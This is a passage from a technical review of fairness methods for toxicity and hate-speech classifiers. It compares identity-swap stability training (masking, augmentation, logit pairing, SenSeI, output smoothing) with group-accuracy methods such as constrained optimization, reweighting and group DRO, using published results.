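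Even a perfect toxicity classifier can violate statistical parity, as the comments about homosexual people and women showed, but its balanced accuracy is the same for every group. Xu and Strohmer note that individual fairness goes together with equal accuracy when similar individuals have similar labels. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a developer must choose between equal balanced accuracy and verdicts that stay the same when identity terms are swapped.

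### Theorems about cause and effect

Other researchers have proved that individual fairness can guarantee group fairness. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, study text classifiers whose predictions don't change when some attribute that should be irrelevant changes. Which group requirement such a classifier satisfies depends on how the data came about:

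- If the label influences the text, as when a reviewer picks a star rating and then writes a review to match, the classifier satisfies equalized odds.
- If the text influences the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and some common cause links the attribute to the label, the classifier satisfies statistical parity.
- If the text influences the label and the link comes from how researchers selected the data, the classifier satisfies equalized odds, provided that the link is purely spurious.

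Toxicity labels seem to belong with the helpfulness votes, since raters assign them after reading the comment.

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) give conditions under which the individual requirement is equivalent to statistical parity, equalized odds or calibration. They tested this on income data with a simulated protected group. When they added errors to that group's labels, the individually fair predictor satisfied statistical parity almost exactly, with a difference of 0.0005, but had an equalized odds difference of 0.09.

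These theorems don't contradict the example of overt and veiled abuse, where a classifier that ignored identity words satisfied neither equalized odds nor equal balanced accuracy, because word swaps on real comments don't meet the theorems' assumptions. Anthis and Veitch assume that nothing influences both the protected attribute and the rest of the input. In a comment, the topic influences both the identity word and the words around it, which is why contexts differ between groups. They also assume that changing the attribute doesn't change the label, but in asymmetric swaps it does. Finally, they assume that effects don't cancel exactly. The classifier that caught 88.6% of veiled abuse of group B violates this assumption, since it satisfies equalized odds only because its identity effect offsets its composition effect.

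The reverse inference, from group fairness to individual fairness, is even weaker. Veitch and colleagues point out that their group requirements are necessary but not sufficient for stable predictions, because the requirements concern distributions rather than individual cases.

Researchers have debated this inference for statistical parity in particular. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which defines fairness by asking what the prediction would have been had a person belonged to another group, gave conditions under which this requirement leads to statistical parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argued that the two are essentially equivalent. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) replied that for any predictor with statistical parity, one can construct a causal model that fits the data but makes the predictor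 counterfactually unfair. Nobody can observe which causal model is right for people, but this is less of a problem for comments, because researchers can change the word and see what the classifier does.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, tested the relationship on photographs of faces. In one task, the classifier decides whether a person has blond hair. The researchers used an image-editing model to change features associated with sex, such as facial hair and the jawline, and had people discard bad edits, which left 230 images. They counted how often these edits changed the prediction, and did the same for separate edits to hair length. They measured the group gap as the larger of two differences in accuracy between the sexes, one for blond people and one for non-blond people.

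| Training method | Predictions changed by editing sex | Group gap | Predictions changed by editing hair length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 15.3% | 95.5% |
| Penalty for different outputs on edited pairs | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 20.4% | 94.1% |
| Penalty plus imitation of the ordinary model | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 10.9% | 93.1% |

The penalty, which resembles Garg and colleagues' logit pairing, made predictions much more stable when the apparent sex changed, but the group gap grew slightly. The training method from *SenSeI* had a similar result: 8.0% of predictions changed, and the gap was 52.3 points.

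Jung and colleagues attribute this to hair length, which is correlated with sex but stays the same when an edit changes the face. They prove that if a classifier's predictions never change when sex changes, its group gap is no larger than its maximum sensitivity to such a correlated attribute. In the experiment, the penalty made the classifier more sensitive to hair length, apparently because it could no longer use one easy clue and relied more on another. They confirmed the pattern on artificial data, where the penalty did worse on group fairness as they strengthened the correlation.

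They solved this by training the new classifier to imitate an ordinary one that relied less on hair length. The target for each pair of images was the average of the ordinary model's outputs for the original and the edited version. This reduced both kinds of unfairness but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. In a second task, detecting smiles, it also cut the share of changed predictions from 18.1% to 7.9% and the group gap from 7.7 to 1.9 points.

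A toxicity classifier could react in the same way to training on identity swaps. If it can no longer use "Muslim" as a clue, it may rely more on "mosque" or "headscarf", which a swap leaves in place. Making it less sensitive to these words should then improve both individual and group fairness. The image classifier loses nothing by ignoring hair length, which is irrelevant to whether hair is blond. But a toxicity classifier can't ignore the context of a comment, because context is the main evidence of whether the comment is toxic. If one group receives more veiled abuse than another, the classifier has to get better at recognizing that abuse rather than ignore the difference.

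## Training for stable verdicts under identity swaps

A developer whose classifier fails a swap test can change the input comments, the training data, the training objective, or the finished model's scores. Researchers have tried all four on toxic comments, and most methods made verdicts much more stable. Their effect on group fairness is mixed, because they usually make false alarms more even across groups but missed abuse less even.

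### Masking identity words and adding swapped copies

Masking, which Garg and colleagues call blindness, replaces every word on the identity list with the same placeholder before the model processes a comment, in both training and use. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both become "Some people are IDENTITY", so the model must give them the same score. The placeholder still shows that the comment mentions a group, but not which one.

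Swap augmentation changes the training data. For each comment that contains an identity word, the developer creates a copy with a different identity word and the same toxicity label. *FairLangProc* (2025), a paper describing a Python package for fairness in language processing, distinguishes a one-sided version, which keeps only the copy, from a two-sided version, which also keeps the original.

Whether a developer replaces the original comments with swapped copies or keeps both can matter a great deal. In Civil Comments, 30% of the comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with 10% of those containing "american". Suppose the developer makes one copy of every comment with a listed word and picks the replacement word at random. By a rough calculation from the dataset's word counts, if the copies replace the originals, 11% or 12% of the comments containing each word are toxic. If the developer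 keeps the originals, the share for "gay" falls only to about 22%, so the word still predicts toxicity.

Even training on perfectly balanced data doesn't directly force a classifier to give both versions of a comment the same score, because the training loss compares each version with its label, not with the other version.

### Logit pairing

Logit pairing adds that comparison to the loss. Just before a neural network produces its score f(x), it computes a logit g(x), which can be any number. The sigmoid function turns the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

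f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(x)))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and logits of 3.9 and −3.9 give scores of 0.98 and 0.02. Garg and colleagues train the network to minimize

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ × Σ average of |g(x) − g(x′)|

where J is the ordinary loss, which is large if the score is far from the label y, and the average is over the swapped versions x′ of the comment x. To save time, training uses one random swapped version of each comment at a time. Comments with no identity word add nothing to the second sum.

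The weight λ sets how much equal scores count compared with correct ones. Suppose the training data includes "Some people are gay", labeled non-toxic, and the model scores it 0.98. The ordinary loss on that sentence is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. If "Some people are straight" scores 0.02, the logits differ by 7.8. The penalty for this pair is λ times that difference, which is 0.4 if λ is 0.05, 7.8 if λ is 1, and 39 if λ is 5. Training with the smallest weight mostly fits the labels, bringing the two scores only slightly closer, while with the largest the penalty dominates until the logits nearly match.

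Penalizing differences in logits is stricter than penalizing differences in scores when both scores are close to 0 or 1. Scores of 0.98 and 0.998 differ by only 0.018, but their logits differ by 2.3. A logit penalty therefore keeps pushing the two scores together even when no plausible threshold lies between them.

### SenSeI's search for the worst change

A random swap may happen to be one that hardly affects the score, and logit pairing does nothing for comments without a listed word. The training method in *SenSeI*, which has the same name as the paper, addresses both problems by searching for a damaging change to every comment. It minimizes

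L(h) + ρ × R(h)

where L(h) is the average classification loss, R(h) is the largest average change in output that an adversary can cause, and ρ is a weight like λ in logit pairing. For toxicity, the method works as follows:

1. Before training, learn the distance between comments from identity swaps. It ignores movement in 25 directions among BERT's 768 numbers for each comment.
2. Draw 256 comments, half of them toxic.
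3. For each comment, start from its 768 numbers and take 10 small steps within the 25 directions, each chosen to move the classifier's output further from the original.
4. Calculate the squared difference between the logits before and after the search.
5. Adjust the classifier to reduce the classification loss plus ρ times this difference, and return to step 2.

When the allowance ε is above zero, the adversary can also move in directions that add to the distance, but it incurs a penalty for each unit. Training raises this penalty when the average distance exceeds ε and lowers it when the average is below ε.

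SenSR, an earlier method, uses the same learned distance and a similar search, but trains the classifier to label the altered comment correctly rather than to match its output on the original. SenSeI's requirement that the outputs match is stronger, because two outputs can both be fairly accurate and still differ.

### The first test, on Wikipedia comments

Garg and colleagues compared masking, swap augmentation and logit pairing on convolutional networks, an older design that detects predictive patterns in short runs of words. They trained each model ten times on the 160,000 Wikipedia comments and averaged the results. The swap gaps below are for non-toxic comments from the other forum. The group gaps are average differences between pairs of identity words, in percentage points, at a threshold of 0.5.

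| Training | Swap gap, training words | Swap gap, held-out words | Non-toxic accuracy gap | Toxic accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 4.1 | 11.2 |

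Logit pairing with λ = 1 removed 95% of the swap gap. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But Garg and colleagues measured it on the full Wikipedia test set, where identity words are less common, so a stable AUC doesn't rule out changes on comments that contain them. On those comments, the methods that reduced the swap gap flagged fewer harmless comments but also caught fewer toxic ones.

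Strong logit pairing more than halved the gap in non-toxic accuracy but raised the gap in toxic accuracy from 8.2 to 10.4 points. Whether this improved group fairness in the sense of equal balanced accuracy depends on how the two gaps combine. Gaps that favor the same group add up in balanced accuracy, while gaps that favor opposite groups partly cancel, so

½ × |toxic gap − non-toxic gap| ≤ balanced-accuracy gap ≤ ½ × (toxic gap + non-toxic gap)

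The inequality also holds for averages over all pairs. Applying it to the published gaps gives these limits, in percentage points:

| Training | Lowest possible balanced-accuracy gap | Highest possible balanced-accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 8.30 |
| Masking | 3.75 | 7.65 |
| Swapped copies | 0.90 | 7.40 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 1.00 | 6.80 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 3.25 | 7.15 |
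| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 3.55 | 7.65 |

Every method lowers the ceiling on the balanced-accuracy gap by between 0.65 and 1.5 points, but also raises the floor. The ordinary model's gap was probably well below its ceiling, because overreacting to an identity word moves accuracy on toxic and non-toxic text in opposite directions. The gap, which Garg and colleagues did not report, could therefore have grown in training even though its ceiling fell.

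The results are clearer when judged by equalized odds. Light logit pairing halved the swap gap and reduced both group gaps, although the fall in the gap for accuracy on toxic text, from 8.2 to 7.8, is small enough to be chance. Stronger pairing made verdicts more stable but left a wider gap in accuracy on toxic text.

The methods also reach consistency in different ways, as the scores for five versions of "Some people are ___" show:

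| Training | "gay" | "Muslim" | "Jewish" | "straight" | "Christian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Masking | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Swapped copies | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

At a threshold of 0.5, masking still flags the harmless sentence about gay people, and now also the ones about straight, Muslim and Jewish people. The sentence about Christians isn't flagged, but only because "christian" was a held-out word that the program didn't mask. Comments that mention any identity group tend to be toxic more often than others, so the placeholder is weak evidence of toxicity. The placeholder alone scores 0.54, while a lone identity word scores 0.12 on average in the logit-pairing model. Judged only by the swap gap, both models would look nearly perfect.

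Training on swapped copies was the weakest method. It barely reduced the swap gap on real non-toxic comments. The gap rose from 0.180 to 0.226 on non-toxic templates but fell from 0.241 to 0.155 on toxic comments.

None of the methods reduced the gap much for identity words left out of training. With λ = 1 it fell only from 0.091 to 0.084, and with λ = 5 it fell only to 0.076. One would expect this if training mainly makes the listed words' embeddings similar.

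### Tests on pretrained language models

Pretrained models might generalize this training to more words, because they already represent related words similarly. Dorner and colleagues tested logit pairing with λ = 5 on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, using Civil Comments of up to 64 tokens and averaging five runs. They counted how often a comment and a single modified version got the same verdict. This measure is more lenient than prediction consistency, which requires agreement across all versions.

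| Training | Swaps from the 50-word list | Swaps from a larger word list | Rewrites by a language model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.4% | 81.3% | 76.7% | 88.4% |
| Pairing on the 50-word list | 98.3% | 89.1% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Pairing on the larger list | 93.1% | 98.2% | 90.5% | 87.2% |
| Pairing on rewrites | 95.3% | 97.1% | 95.4% | 85.9% |

Pairing on the 50-word list improved results on the other two kinds of change about half as much as training on those changes directly. The improvement transferred much better than Garg and colleagues found, though the larger list presumably shares many words with the smaller one. Training on rewrites transferred best but lowered balanced accuracy by 2.5 points. Dorner and colleagues reported no results by group.

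*SenSeI*'s toxicity experiment measured both individual and group fairness. The researchers froze a BERT model already fine-tuned on a separate set of comments, then trained a small network on the 768 numbers it outputs for each comment. They repeated this on ten random splits of the data, with 25 of the 50 identity words available during training. The nine groups came from human annotations, and the table's last two columns show standard deviations across those groups, in percentage points.

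| Training | Balanced accuracy | Prediction consistency | Spread of balanced accuracy | Spread of plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 62.1% | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| SenSeI | 79.1% | 77.3% | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| SenSR | 79.4% | 72.9% | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Logit pairing | 79.5% | 76.3% | 3.8 | 5.6 |

All three methods improved both individual and group fairness. SenSeI has the best fairness figures, but it beat logit pairing on consistency by one point, while each method's results varied by four or five points between splits. So these results show little advantage for the elaborate search over random swaps. Even with SenSeI, the verdict on almost a quarter of comments depended on the identity word. This may be partly because the BERT model was frozen and its own training included no fairness penalty.

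Plain accuracy mostly reflects harmless comments, which made up over 80% of the data, so the large fall in its spread suggests that the false alarm rates became more even, as in Garg and colleagues' experiment. *SenSeI* does not report toxic and non-toxic accuracy separately, so the gap in toxic accuracy could have widened without showing in these results.

The worst-served groups may also have lost accuracy even though the spread narrowed. Overall balanced accuracy fell by 1.6 points with SenSeI. If the average across the nine groups fell by the same amount, a group one standard deviation below that average would have lost 1.6 points and regained 0.9 from the narrower spread, a net loss of 0.7 points. Comments about identity groups may have fared better than comments in general, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

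Improving consistency doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *SenSeI*'s other text experiment, which predicted occupations from biographies, consistency rose from 94.2% to 97.7% and the average gap in true positive rates between women and men fell from 8.0 to 5.4 points, while balanced accuracy barely changed. Gender words are mostly misleading evidence of occupation, whereas identity words carry some information about whether a comment is abusive. Ashktorab and colleagues, who used SenSeI to train a BERT toxicity classifier for their study of practitioners, also found that it improved both individual and group fairness.

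The evidence is less favorable for hate speech. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on Gab and Stormfront posts and measured how much toxic accuracy and non-toxic accuracy each varied across identity words. The two standard deviations are given here in percentage points, and half their sum is again a ceiling, this time on the standard deviation of balanced accuracy.

| Training | Gab: toxic | Gab: non-toxic | Gab: ceiling | Stormfront: toxic | Stormfront: non-toxic | Stormfront: ceiling |
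|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.3 | 23.0 | 30.7 | 40.8 | 25.3 | 33.1 |
| Masking | 39.0 | 20.3 | 29.7 | 43.4 | 25.9 | 34.7 |
| Pairing, swaps of non-hateful posts | 39.6 | 20.1 | 29.9 | 42.5 | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Pairing, plausible swaps | 37.5 | 20.5 | 29.0 | 42.8 | 23.1 | 33.0 |

On Gab, the spread of non-toxic accuracy fell, and so did the ceiling. On Stormfront, the spread of toxic accuracy rose with every method, and the ceiling rose with masking and with one kind of pairing. So the ceiling does not always fall as it did in Garg and colleagues' results. But these spreads are so large that chance probably accounts for much of them. A standard deviation of 40 points is close to the maximum of 50, which would occur if the classifier got all the posts right for half the words and none for the other half. With 77 identity words and about 11,000 Stormfront posts, many words must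 have had only a few hateful test posts.

Masking also made these classifiers less accurate. The F1 score fell from 73.3 to 71.2 on Gab and from 78.5 to 70.9 on Stormfront.

### Swapped training data in Dutch

*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* tested swapped copies on BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT already fine-tuned to detect hate speech. The researchers generated four sets of swapped posts from 2,649 posts that mentioned a social group. They made one set with the GPT-2 likelihood filter, one with hand-made lists of interchangeable words, and two with a language model, only one of which used a fixed word list. They fine-tuned a separate model on each set and tested it on 17 toxic and 17 non-toxic templates, each filled with 85 identity words. The swap gap here compares predicted labels instead of scores.

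| Training data added | Swap gap, non-toxic templates | Swap gap, toxic templates | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Likelihood filter | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Hand-made lists | 0.003 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Language model, free choice | 0.011 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Language model, fixed list | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

All four models became almost perfectly consistent on harmless sentences, a far better result for swapped copies than Garg and colleagues obtained, but they became less consistent on toxic sentences. There, the gap for skin-color words fell from 0.31 to between 0.11 and 0.27, but it rose for nearly every other category.

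The researchers call the result for toxic templates counterintuitive and suggest that unrealistic swapped posts added noise. A change in how the models used identity words is at least as plausible an explanation. On ordinary test posts, the share of offensive posts correctly labeled fell from 91% to about 80%, while the share of appropriate posts correctly labeled rose from 72% to 81–84%. The original model seems to have flagged posts readily when they mentioned a group, which made it consistent on toxic templates because it flagged nearly every version. Once the model relied less on the identity word, phrases such as "destroy [identity term]" probably fell closer to the decision boundary, where a small remaining difference between identity words could change the label.

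The equalized odds results may not be an independent test of whether individual fairness improves group fairness, because the researchers appear to have calculated them on the same templates. Every group occurs in identical contexts in these templates, so composition effects are impossible and any group gap must come from the identity words. Real comments about different groups don't match in this way. The study also had no control model trained on an equal amount of additional unswapped data, and the researchers acknowledge that the extra data may explain some of the improvement in performance.

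### Smoothing a finished model's outputs

A developer who can't retrain a model can adjust its outputs instead. Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, treat the comments as points in a graph and connect those that are similar. They then choose new outputs that stay close to the original ones but differ little between connected comments, by minimizing

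Σ (fᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ × Σ Wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

Here ŷᵢ is the model's original output for comment i, such as its logit, and fᵢ is the new one. The second sum runs over all pairs of comments. Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between comments i and j, which decreases with distance and is zero beyond a cut-off. The distance is the one that *SenSeI* learns from swaps, so a comment and its swapped versions are close together.

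The ordinary convolutional network scored the five sentences between 0.02 and 0.98. If each sentence is connected to the other four with a strength of 1, smoothing with λ = 30, the value Petersen and colleagues chose for toxicity, leaves the average logit unchanged and shrinks each sentence's deviation from it by a factor of 151. All five scores end up at about 0.30, so at a threshold of 0.5, "Some people are gay" is no longer flagged, and neither are the others. With only the "gay" and "straight" versions, however, the average logit would be zero, so one score would end up just above 0.5 and the other just below, and the verdicts would still differ.

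In a replication of *SenSeI*'s toxicity experiment, smoothing raised prediction consistency from 61.4% to 84.4% and lowered balanced accuracy only from 80.9% to 80.3%. Both results are better than SenSeI's. But the test gave smoothing an advantage it would lack on a real site. Petersen and colleagues smoothed about 235,700 predictions together, 227,500 of them for swapped versions of the test comments. The method wasn't given information about which comments were swapped versions, but nearly every comment with an identity word had its own variants as neighbors.

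On a live site, a comment's neighbors would be other people's comments. Petersen and colleagues propose handling a new comment by keeping the existing outputs fixed and computing

fᵢ = (ŷᵢ + λ × Σ Wᵢⱼ fⱼ) / (1 + λ × Σ Wᵢⱼ)

With λ = 30, a comment with a single strongly connected neighbor would take about 97% of its output from that neighbor. A site would find it hard to justify removing someone's comment mainly because of what another person wrote. It could instead generate identity-swapped versions of each new comment and average their outputs, but with the usual list of identity terms it would have to run the classifier 50 times per comment.

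Petersen and colleagues reported no group results for toxicity. In a smaller experiment, they smoothed a model that rated words as positive or negative and whose ratings differed between people's names. This made the names' ratings more alike and narrowed the gap between names common among white and Black Americans. Every name should get the same rating in that task, so treating individual names equally also makes the two groups' averages equal. Equal treatment of individual comments doesn't guarantee equal group averages in toxicity scoring, because comments about different groups should often get different scores.

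### Fewer false alarms, more missed abuse

Most of these results occur because stability training makes the classifier rely less on identity words. Those words had inflated the scores of harmless comments, so false alarms fall, especially for the groups whose words were most strongly associated with abuse. Verdicts become more stable under swaps, and accuracy on non-toxic comments becomes more equal across groups. But the words had also pushed some abusive comments above the threshold, and the classifier now misses part of that abuse, including many of the 83 toxic comments that Garg and colleagues' model lost with λ = 5.

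In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), researchers removed random subsets of up to 25 identity words from a hate speech classifier's input, repeating each subset size five times. They measured false alarms on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mentioned the groups these words refer to and contained no hate speech except in quotations. As they removed more words, false alarms decreased, but the classifier also became worse at detecting hate speech.

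For comparison, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained one model to give a post the same output when a random word, rather than another identity word, replaced its identity word. On harmless sentences from the *New York Times*, the spread of false alarm rates across groups fell from 6.6 to 2.7 points for the Gab classifier and from 11.5 to 1.6 for the Stormfront classifier. Most of the benefit for false alarms therefore seems to come from discounting the identity word, whatever replaces it. But the F1 score on Gab fell to 66.5, so the classifier also lost useful information.

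The effect on toxic accuracy varies more between groups and datasets because it depends on the kind of abuse each group receives. A classifier can recognize most threats and obscenities without the group's name, but it needs the name to recognize insinuations that are offensive only because of whom they target. If one group receives mostly the first kind of abuse and another receives the second, training that removes the effect of identity words widens the gap in toxic accuracy between them, because the classifier can no longer use those words to compensate for the difference.

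A site can recover some of the missed abuse by lowering its threshold, because part of the loss comes from lower scores on all comments with identity words. This doesn't help with asymmetric swaps. If "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" get the same score, every threshold treats them alike. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* therefore recommends that a model learn which contexts make an identity word hateful instead of ignoring the word.

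## Training for equal accuracy across groups

Swap training often makes the rate of missed abuse less equal across groups, because its penalty compares scores without measuring the classifier's accuracy on each group. A developer who cares most about group fairness can train for equal accuracy instead. The usual methods penalize mistakes on comments that mention some groups more heavily than mistakes on other comments. Training this way requires information about which groups each comment mentions, but the finished classifier doesn't need it.

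### Penalties that rise until every group passes

Constrained optimization starts from a requirement for each group, such as a balanced accuracy of at least 95%, and looks for the most accurate classifier that meets all of them. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, treat this as a game between two players. One player adjusts the classifier to make this sum as small as possible:

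ordinary loss + Σ λ_g × violation_g

Here violation_g is how far group g falls short of its requirement, and λ_g is a penalty weight. The other player adjusts the weights to maximize the sum, so it raises λ_g while group g falls short.

Suppose the requirement is 95% and the classifier's balanced accuracy on comments about Muslims is 77%. The violation is 0.18, and in the simplest version each round adds a multiple of 0.18 to the group's weight. Training penalizes mistakes on these comments more and more heavily until the classifier changes. If balanced accuracy reaches 96%, the violation is −0.01 and the weight starts to fall. The developer therefore chooses the requirement and training determines the weight, whereas in logit pairing the developer has to choose the weight.

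Neural networks are hard to train on accuracy directly. They learn through small changes that reduce their loss, but a small change usually alters no verdicts, so accuracy stays the same and can't be used to choose between changes. Training therefore needs a smooth substitute for accuracy. The substitute might count a harmless comment that scores 0.45 as 0.45 of a mistake, even though a site with a threshold of 0.5 would correctly leave the comment up. If the penalty weights also depend on the substitute, the classifier ends up meeting the requirement for the substitute rather than for accuracy.

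*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) solves this by using the stand-in only to adjust the classifier and setting the penalty weights from the real count of mistakes. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints with Applications to Fairness* (2018) reports that this can give higher accuracy while still meeting the constraints. Google's TensorFlow Constrained Optimization library (TFCO) provides the method.

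Cotter and colleagues point out that a classifier that meets its requirements on the training data will usually miss them slightly on new data. A large network could miss them by more, because it can fit its training comments so closely that it meets the requirements for every group. The penalty weights then fall to zero and no longer influence the classifier, however it performs on new comments. Cotter and colleagues propose setting the weights using separate validation data. How well the requirements carry over to new data then depends mainly on the size of the validation set and the number of requirements, not on the size of the network. Using separate data helped in their experiments, but it is harder to do for rare groups, because a validation set would contain very few toxic comments about them.

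The theory's guarantees can also conflict with individual fairness, because they apply to a random choice among the versions of the classifier produced during training. A site that drew a version at random for each comment could delete one comment and leave up an identical one. Deploying a single version avoids this but gives up the guarantees.

### A loss for unequal accuracy

Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2024), in *Fairly Accurate*, add the gap between groups to the loss:

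overall loss + λ × Σ (E_i − E_j)²

E_i is the average loss on posts about group i, weighted so that both labels count equally, and the sum runs over all pairs of groups. Squaring the gaps makes large ones matter most, since a gap of 0.2 adds four times as much as a gap of 0.1. The formula also needs the overall loss because a classifier that was equally bad for every group would have no gaps.

They describe this as the first smooth loss that corresponds one-to-one to equal accuracy. This claim is too strong, because two groups can have the same average loss and different accuracy. In an unweighted example with ten comments about each group, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on nine comments about group A and 0.02 on the other. For group B, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.75 on seven comments and 0.45 on three. The average loss is about 0.44 for both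 groups, so the penalty is close to zero, but accuracy is 90% for group A and 70% for group B.

The loss still worked well in their experiment, which trained models to detect which racial or ethnic groups a post is about:

| Balanced accuracy on posts about | Ordinary training | Accuracy-parity loss |
|---|---|---|
| Native Americans | 65.0% | 79.0% |
| Pacific Islanders | 67.9% | 78.3% |
| White people | 75.0% | 82.6% |
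| Asian people | 80.3% | 83.2% |
| Latinx people | 81.1% | 83.5% |
| Middle Eastern people | 84.9% | 83.4% |
| Black people | 86.9% | 83.9% |
| Average | 77.3% | 82.0% |
| Largest gap | 21.9 points | 5.5 points |

The gap narrowed mostly because results improved for the worst-served groups, though the two best-served groups lost some accuracy. It is unclear whether toxicity classifiers would benefit as much, because the ordinary model detected posts about the rarest groups very poorly and so had a lot of room for improvement.

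Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, applied a two-group version to toxicity itself. They also addressed a practical problem, which is that people often don't know how much accuracy they would give up for fairness until they see the options. Their training objective is

α × classification loss + (1 − α) × fairness loss

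where α runs from 0 to 1. Training a BERT classifier took about 100 minutes for each value of α. Instead of repeating this, they trained a hypernetwork, a second network that produces the classifier's parameters for any α. Five settings took about 260 minutes in total, compared with 500 for separate runs.

On Civil Comments that mention men or women, the results were:

| α | Accuracy difference between the groups | Overall accuracy | F1 score |
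|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.9 points | 84.7% | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 3.3 points | 84.6% | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 2.6 points | 84.5% | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 points | 84.5% | 0.60 |
| 0.00 | 0.3 points | 84.4% | 0.58 |

Training for equal accuracy barely lowered overall accuracy, but the F1 score fell from 0.65 to 0.58. F1 depends on how well the classifier finds toxic comments, which make up only about 14% of this data. In a separate run with the fairness loss as a penalty, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 84.5% on comments about women and rose from 82.5% to 84.2% on comments about men, so about half of the reduction in the gap came from lower accuracy on comments about women.

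For the second dataset, Gupta and colleagues grouped tweets by whether the author seemed to write in African American English. The accuracy difference between the groups fell from 5.9 points to 0.1. But about 97% of the tweets in African American English were labeled toxic, so accuracy on them barely reflects how often the classifier raises false alarms. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be biased and leave that to future work. Plain accuracy is a poor target for data like this, and balanced accuracy would have been safer.

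### Changing how much each comment counts

Reweighting leaves the loss function alone and changes how much each training comment contributes to it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, give a comment with label y and identity word z the weight

w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

P(y | z) is the share of comments containing identity word z that have label y, and Q(y) is the share that the developer wants for every word. In the Wikipedia data, 57.4% of the comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with 9.6% overall. If the developer sets Q to the overall shares, a toxic comment containing "gay" gets a weight of Q(y) / P(y | z) = 0.096 / 0.574, or about 0.17. A non-toxic one gets 0.904 / 0.426, or about 2.1. Toxic comments then make up 9.6% of the total weight of comments containing "gay", so the word no longer predicts the label.

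Zhang and colleagues justify the formula by treating the real dataset as a skewed sample from an ideal one in which no identity word predicts toxicity. They prove that the weights undo the skew if a comment's chance of entering the sample depends only on its label and its identity word, not on the rest of the text. This assumption is doubtful for online abuse, since people attack different groups in different ways. The weights can remove the link between "gay" and toxicity, but they don't make veiled abuse easier to detect. On three datasets, the method reduced bias about as well as adding or altering training comments, without significantly hurting accuracy.

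Resampling has much the same effect. The developer repeats comments from combinations of identity and label that have too few, or drops comments from combinations that have too many. Dixon and colleagues used a variant, adding new Wikipedia passages instead of copies. Zhang and colleagues object that additions like these are expensive because they require careful matching by identity, label and even length. Researchers have also tested resampling on gender swaps in biographies.

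The target of the weighting matters as well. Zhang and colleagues give every identity word the same share of toxic comments. Surana instead gives every cell the same total weight, using

w = N / (G × n_g)

where N is the number of training comments, G the number of cells, and n_g the number of comments in the cell. Each identity then counts as half toxic and half harmless. The weights vary enormously, because harmless comments that mention no identity make up around 85% of the data. One comment from a cell of 200 can count as much as several hundred of them, which is why Surana caps the weights at 50.

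A more drastic option is to stop the classifier from representing the identity at all. In *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) trained a second classifier to predict the identity from BERT's internal representations, and adjusted BERT to make that prediction harder. The F1 score for toxicity stayed at 0.63 or 0.64, while masking words associated with identities reduced it to 0.55. When the researchers left comments about religion out of the training data, the F1 score on those comments was 0.57 for the ordinary model and 0.58 or 0.59 for the versions trained to hide specific identities. They ran each configuration only once, so improvements this small could be due to chance.

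### Training on the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. In practice, the developer gives each group a weight q_g and updates it after every batch:

q_g ← q_g × exp(η × L_g)

L_g is the group's loss on the batch, and η controls how fast the weights move. Groups with high losses gain weight, so they have more influence on the next update. Unlike constrained optimization, the method has no target at which it stops pushing to lower a group's loss.

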